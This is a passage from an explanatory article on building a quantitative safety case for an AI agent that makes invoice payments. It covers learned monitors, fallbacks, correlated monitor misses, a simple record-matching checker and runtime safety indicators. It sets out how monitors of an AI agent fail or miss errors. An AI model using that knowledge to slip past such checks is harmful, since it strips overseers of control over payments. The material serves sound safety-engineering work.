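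If three assumptions each hold 95% of the time, all three hold at once 86% of the time if they fail independently, and 95% of the time if they always fail together. Treating linked assumptions as independent therefore makes a system look less safe than it is, while treating linked monitors as independent makes it look safer than it is.

The logic of the argument needs checking too. Ruchkin and colleagues explain that the assumption of no missed obstacles matters only when the robot has detected nothing, and the assumption of no false detections only when it has detected something. Their published formula swaps these conditions, so a monitor built from it would check for missed obstacles at the wrong times.

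### From wrong clicks to wrong payments

Suppose 2% of the agent's 10,000 daily clicks are wrong, and 5% of those would lead to a wrong payment if nothing stopped them. That makes 200 wrong clicks a day, 10 of them harmful. If the monitor misses a share *m* of the harmful clicks and the fallback fails on a share *f* of those the monitor catches, the number of wrong payments a day is

10 × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*].

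With *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, the monitor misses 2 of the 10 harmful clicks and the fallback fails on 10% of the other 8, which leaves 2.8 wrong payments a day. A 5% false alarm rate on the agent's 9,800 correct clicks also adds 490 interruptions.

The monitor and fallback prevent 72% of the wrong payments, which leaves 2.8 a day. That is 560 times the 0.005 a day that the top claim allows. Even a perfect monitor would leave one a day because the fallback sometimes fails. Halving the monitor's miss rate would reduce the 2.8 to 1.9, and halving the fallback's failure rate would reduce it to 2.4.

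This calculation has to use the miss rate for harmful clicks. A monitor could miss half of the harmful clicks and 18.4% of the harmless wrong ones and still have an overall miss rate of 20%. It would then let through 5.5 wrong payments a day, about twice the number calculated from the overall rate.

Interruptions can also cause harm. If a clerk handling a false alarm turns a correct payment into a wrong one once in 1,000 times, the 490 interruptions add about 0.5 wrong payments a day. At a rate of 1.5%, the false alarms would cause about as many wrong payments as the monitor prevents.

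The harmful share of 5% is itself an estimate from a sample. For the error rates in their safety case for an object detector, Salvi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error:

Δ = *z* √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)/*n*)

Here *γ* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the company examined 400 wrong clicks and found that 20 were harmful, the margin is about 2 percentage points. The true number of harmful clicks could then be between about 6 and 14 a day.

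### When two monitors miss the same errors

The first monitor misses 20% of the harmful clicks, and the company might add a second that misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 6% of the harmful clicks get past both monitors (0.2 × 0.3). If the second monitor misses 70% of the clicks that the first one misses, 14% get past both (0.2 × 0.7).

| Monitors | Harmful clicks missed | Wrong payments a day |
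|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 20% | 2.8 |
| Both, with independent misses | 6% | 1.5 |
| Both, with linked misses | 14% | 2.3 |

If the company wrongly assumed independence, it would expect the second monitor to prevent 1.3 wrong payments a day, when it actually prevents about 0.5. If the second monitor also flags 5% of the correct clicks, interruptions could rise to as many as 980 a day.

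A figure of 70% is not extreme, because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between the two monitors' misses, which is lower than the 0.53 that Bugaud measured between the errors of vision-language models from different families.

Misses can coincide even if separate teams build the monitors and share no code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some cases are harder than others for any design. If one component has failed, the case is probably a hard one, so the other component is more likely to fail too.

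For example, suppose a fifth of the harmful clicks come from stale screenshots. The first monitor misses 80% of these and 5% of the rest, while the second misses 90% and 15%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. But even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.15, or 15%, of the harmful clicks. In general, the joint miss rate is

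*m*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>),

where *θ* is a monitor's chance of missing a particular kind of case. The covariance is 0.09 in this example, and it would be zero if the second monitor did equally well on stale and current screenshots. A second monitor is therefore most useful if it is good at the cases that are hard for the first.

### How many errors a test needs

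To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, the company needs a sample of about 300 errors, all of which the monitor caught. If the true miss rate were 1%, the monitor would have about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of catching all 300. A single miss raises the number of errors needed to about 470.

Collecting 300 harmful clicks at 10 a day takes 30 working days, and somebody has to check every click to find the harmful ones the monitor missed. The company could provoke errors faster on a copy of the program, but would then have to argue that the provoked errors resemble those in daily work.

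The same method is too slow for the top claim, because the company would need to process about 300,000 invoices without a wrong payment, which would take 600 working days. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. The tests must match the mix of cases in real use, and the testers must be able to tell right results from wrong ones. For a stricter claim, the company needs evidence from how it builds the system.

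### A learned monitor and a simple checker

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The plant has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

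They call such a component "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be one that never fails, however long it runs. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the complex component fails in a given case, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the simple one is not perfect, then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

Multiplying is valid here because the simple component either has a fault or it doesn't, and a hard case for the complex component doesn't change that. The bound is also cautious because it assumes that if the simple component has a fault, it fails every time the complex one does.

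The two components may still share a sensor or a mistaken requirement. For a complex system watched by a simple monitor, Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for shared parts. The rate of undetected failures is at most

*M* + *F* × *P*,

where *F* is the failure rate of the complex system, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures that come from shared parts.

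In the invoice example, the agent, the learned monitor and the fallback form the complex system, with *F* = 2.8 wrong payments a day. The simple component is a short program that releases a payment only if the account, amount and approval match company records that the agent can't edit. Any other payment stays a draft until a clerk creates a matching record.

If the engineers can justify a 1 in 1,000 chance that this program has a fault, *F* × *P* is 0.0028 wrong payments a day, or one in about 179,000 invoices. This meets the top claim if shared causes, such as a mistake in the records, add no more than 0.0022 a day. Without the learned monitor and its fallback, *F* would be 10 and *F* × *P* would be 0.01, twice the limit.

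The figure of 0.0028 is an average weighted by how likely the engineers think a fault is, and the company will probably never observe it. The program is most likely sound and lets no wrong payment through. If it does have a fault, up to 2.8 wrong payments a day could go out until somebody notices.

The same reasoning does not work for the learned monitor. The company has seen it miss errors, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and multiplying by 1 gives no reduction. The monitor reduces risk only through its miss rate. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" component, whose failures are rare enough to disregard in practice. A monitor that misses 20% of errors is far from quasi-perfect as well.

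Even a correctly implemented monitor does not help if it checks the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. Its software treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the software reset the connection, which blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to regain control. The monitor followed its rule correctly, but a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a fault. A sharpness check on screenshots has the same weakness, because the agent can misread a sharp screenshot.

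Efforts to avoid false alarms can make a monitor depend on the system it watches. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer could warn of low fuel, but its warning took effect only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it let the checker block a payment only when the agent also reported low confidence.

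### Safety performance indicators

A safety case describes the system that the company tested. Lee and colleagues point out that vendors can update a model without notice, so a company that depends on a vendor's model cannot assume that the system it tested will stay the same.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses such changes with safety performance indicators. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard covers products that operate without human intervention, including farm vehicles and small drones. A company would have to adapt it for an office agent.

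*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. But a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as wrong payments. Leading indicators, such as a rise in alarms, can warn earlier. Under UL 4600, a company can't rely on lagging indicators alone.

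*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) derives the measurements from the safety case. For each claim, engineers ask what could make it false in operation, then decide what to monitor and what result should trigger a review. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the triggers include a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in tests, images outside the range of the test images, a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration, and an unapproved software version.

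The invoice company could use these indicators:

| Subclaim | Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects misreadings | Known errors in weekly test invoices that it misses | More than 30 in 100 |
| It detects them in time | Alarms that come after the click has gone through | Any |
| The fallback is safe | Known errors that the clerk approves | More than 10 in 50 |
| The monitor does not fail with the agent | Wrong payments without any alarm | More than the tests predict |
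| Conditions stay within the domain | Program version and button positions | Any unapproved change |

The triggers have to allow for chance. If the monitor's true miss rate is still 20%, there is less than a 1% chance each week that it will miss more than 30 of 100 known errors. A 10% margin, as in the car example, can be too narrow. At 2.8 wrong payments a day, the company would expect 56 in 20 working days, but chance alone would push the count more than 10% above that in about one month in four.

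In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach, engineers respond to a trigger by assessing which parts of the safety case it affects. They must either explain why the system is still safe or restrict its use. A car operator might lower the speed limit or take the whole fleet off the road. The invoice company could lower the agent's payment limit or withdraw its permission to pay.

The set of indicators may have gaps, and Ratiu and colleagues suggest "meta-indicators" to find them. One detects losses that occur even though no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. If the agent makes a wrong payment while everything in the table looks normal, the company needs another indicator or a lower threshold.

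### Updating confidence during operation

A threshold gives only a yes or a no. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, let confidence in a claim rise and fall by degrees. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

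One example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.001. In a simulator, the software then examines images in groups of ten. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A group without violations raises belief slightly, while a group with violations moves some of the belief directly to disbelief.

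Suppose two of ten images are violations. Adding eight successes and two failures to the test results would lower belief by less than 0.001. But disbelief within the group of ten is 2/12, or 17%. If the penalty moves that share of the belief, belief falls to about 0.80.

Such a sharp drop makes a good early warning, but 0.80 is not an estimate of how many cones the network detects, so the invoice company couldn't use a figure like this to calculate *m*. The method also treats the groups as independent, although one hidden cone can cause violations in several groups in a row. And it requires the true number of cones, which is known in a simulator but not on a real road. This is less of a problem for the invoice agent, because the company can eventually find many of its errors from purchase orders and bank statements.

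Confidence must also be estimated separately for different conditions. Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS, their method for doing this, on street images containing 24,650 pedestrians. The detector found 65% of them overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS gives an expected detection rate of 25% for those conditions, with a plausible range of about 10% to 44%. Because that range is well below 65%, the 22 cases already suggest a real weakness, unless they come from just a few images. Herd and colleagues, however, treat the result mainly as a shortage of data.

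CUBICS depends on recording the conditions correctly. If the software wrongly recorded 1% of the pedestrians seen on clear days as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for fog would double to about 51%. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 because the number of observations would rise, although they report that such mistakes increase it. The invoice agent's software can record a screenshot's size exactly, but it may not detect that a screenshot was stale, so a separate estimate for stale screenshots would be less reliable.

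When confidence falls, somebody also has to revise the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes reopening a claim automatically if its confidence score drops below a threshold such as 0.95. After a change to the system, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain and collect new evidence where necessary. The researchers have so far built only the pre-deployment part, using a nuclear inspection robot as their example. If a vendor replaced the invoice agent's model, the evidence for the simple checker would remain valid, but the company would have to measure the learned monitor's miss rate again.

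### Do the numbers lend false precision?

The figure of 2.8 wrong payments a day comes from four rough estimates: the share of wrong clicks, the harmful share, the miss rate and the fallback's failure rate. If each could be half or twice its assumed value, the result could be anywhere from 0.4 to 21.

The calculation leaves out hazards that nobody thought of. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) questions the usual definition of a safety case because it assumes a "given operating environment". Real environments change, and nobody can define them completely. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly reject claims below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about its requirements always remains. By that practice, the company should claim no better than 1 in 100,000, even though the calculation with the checker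 gave 1 in 179,000.

These estimates are rough, but the company needs the simple checker or some other strong safeguard whichever ones in that range are right. Even at 0.4 wrong payments a day, the agent with only a learned monitor would make about 70 times as many as the limit allows. A safety case that only called the monitor "highly effective" would depend on the same unknowns without showing a reviewer how far the agent was from its target.

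The company can also state its doubts along with its figures. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule for combining them, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident that fewer than 4 wrong payments a day get past the learned monitor and its fallback, and 90% confident that the checker's chance of a fault is below 1 in 1,000, it can be 85% confident that the product of the two figures is below 0.004 a day. This calculation leaves out shared causes of failure, which add to the risk.

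Some parts of the argument can be qualitative. Herd and colleagues note that safety cases in industry usually combine statistics for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. The invoice company can measure its monitor's misses and its clerk's mistakes, but it has to judge whether it has thought of every hazard.

The least certain number is the 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault in the checker, because no test produced it. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. If a reviewer accepts only 1 in 100, the estimate rises to 0.028 wrong payments a day, more than five times the limit. The company would then have to reduce the number of harmful clicks, find stronger evidence for the checker or make a weaker safety claim.
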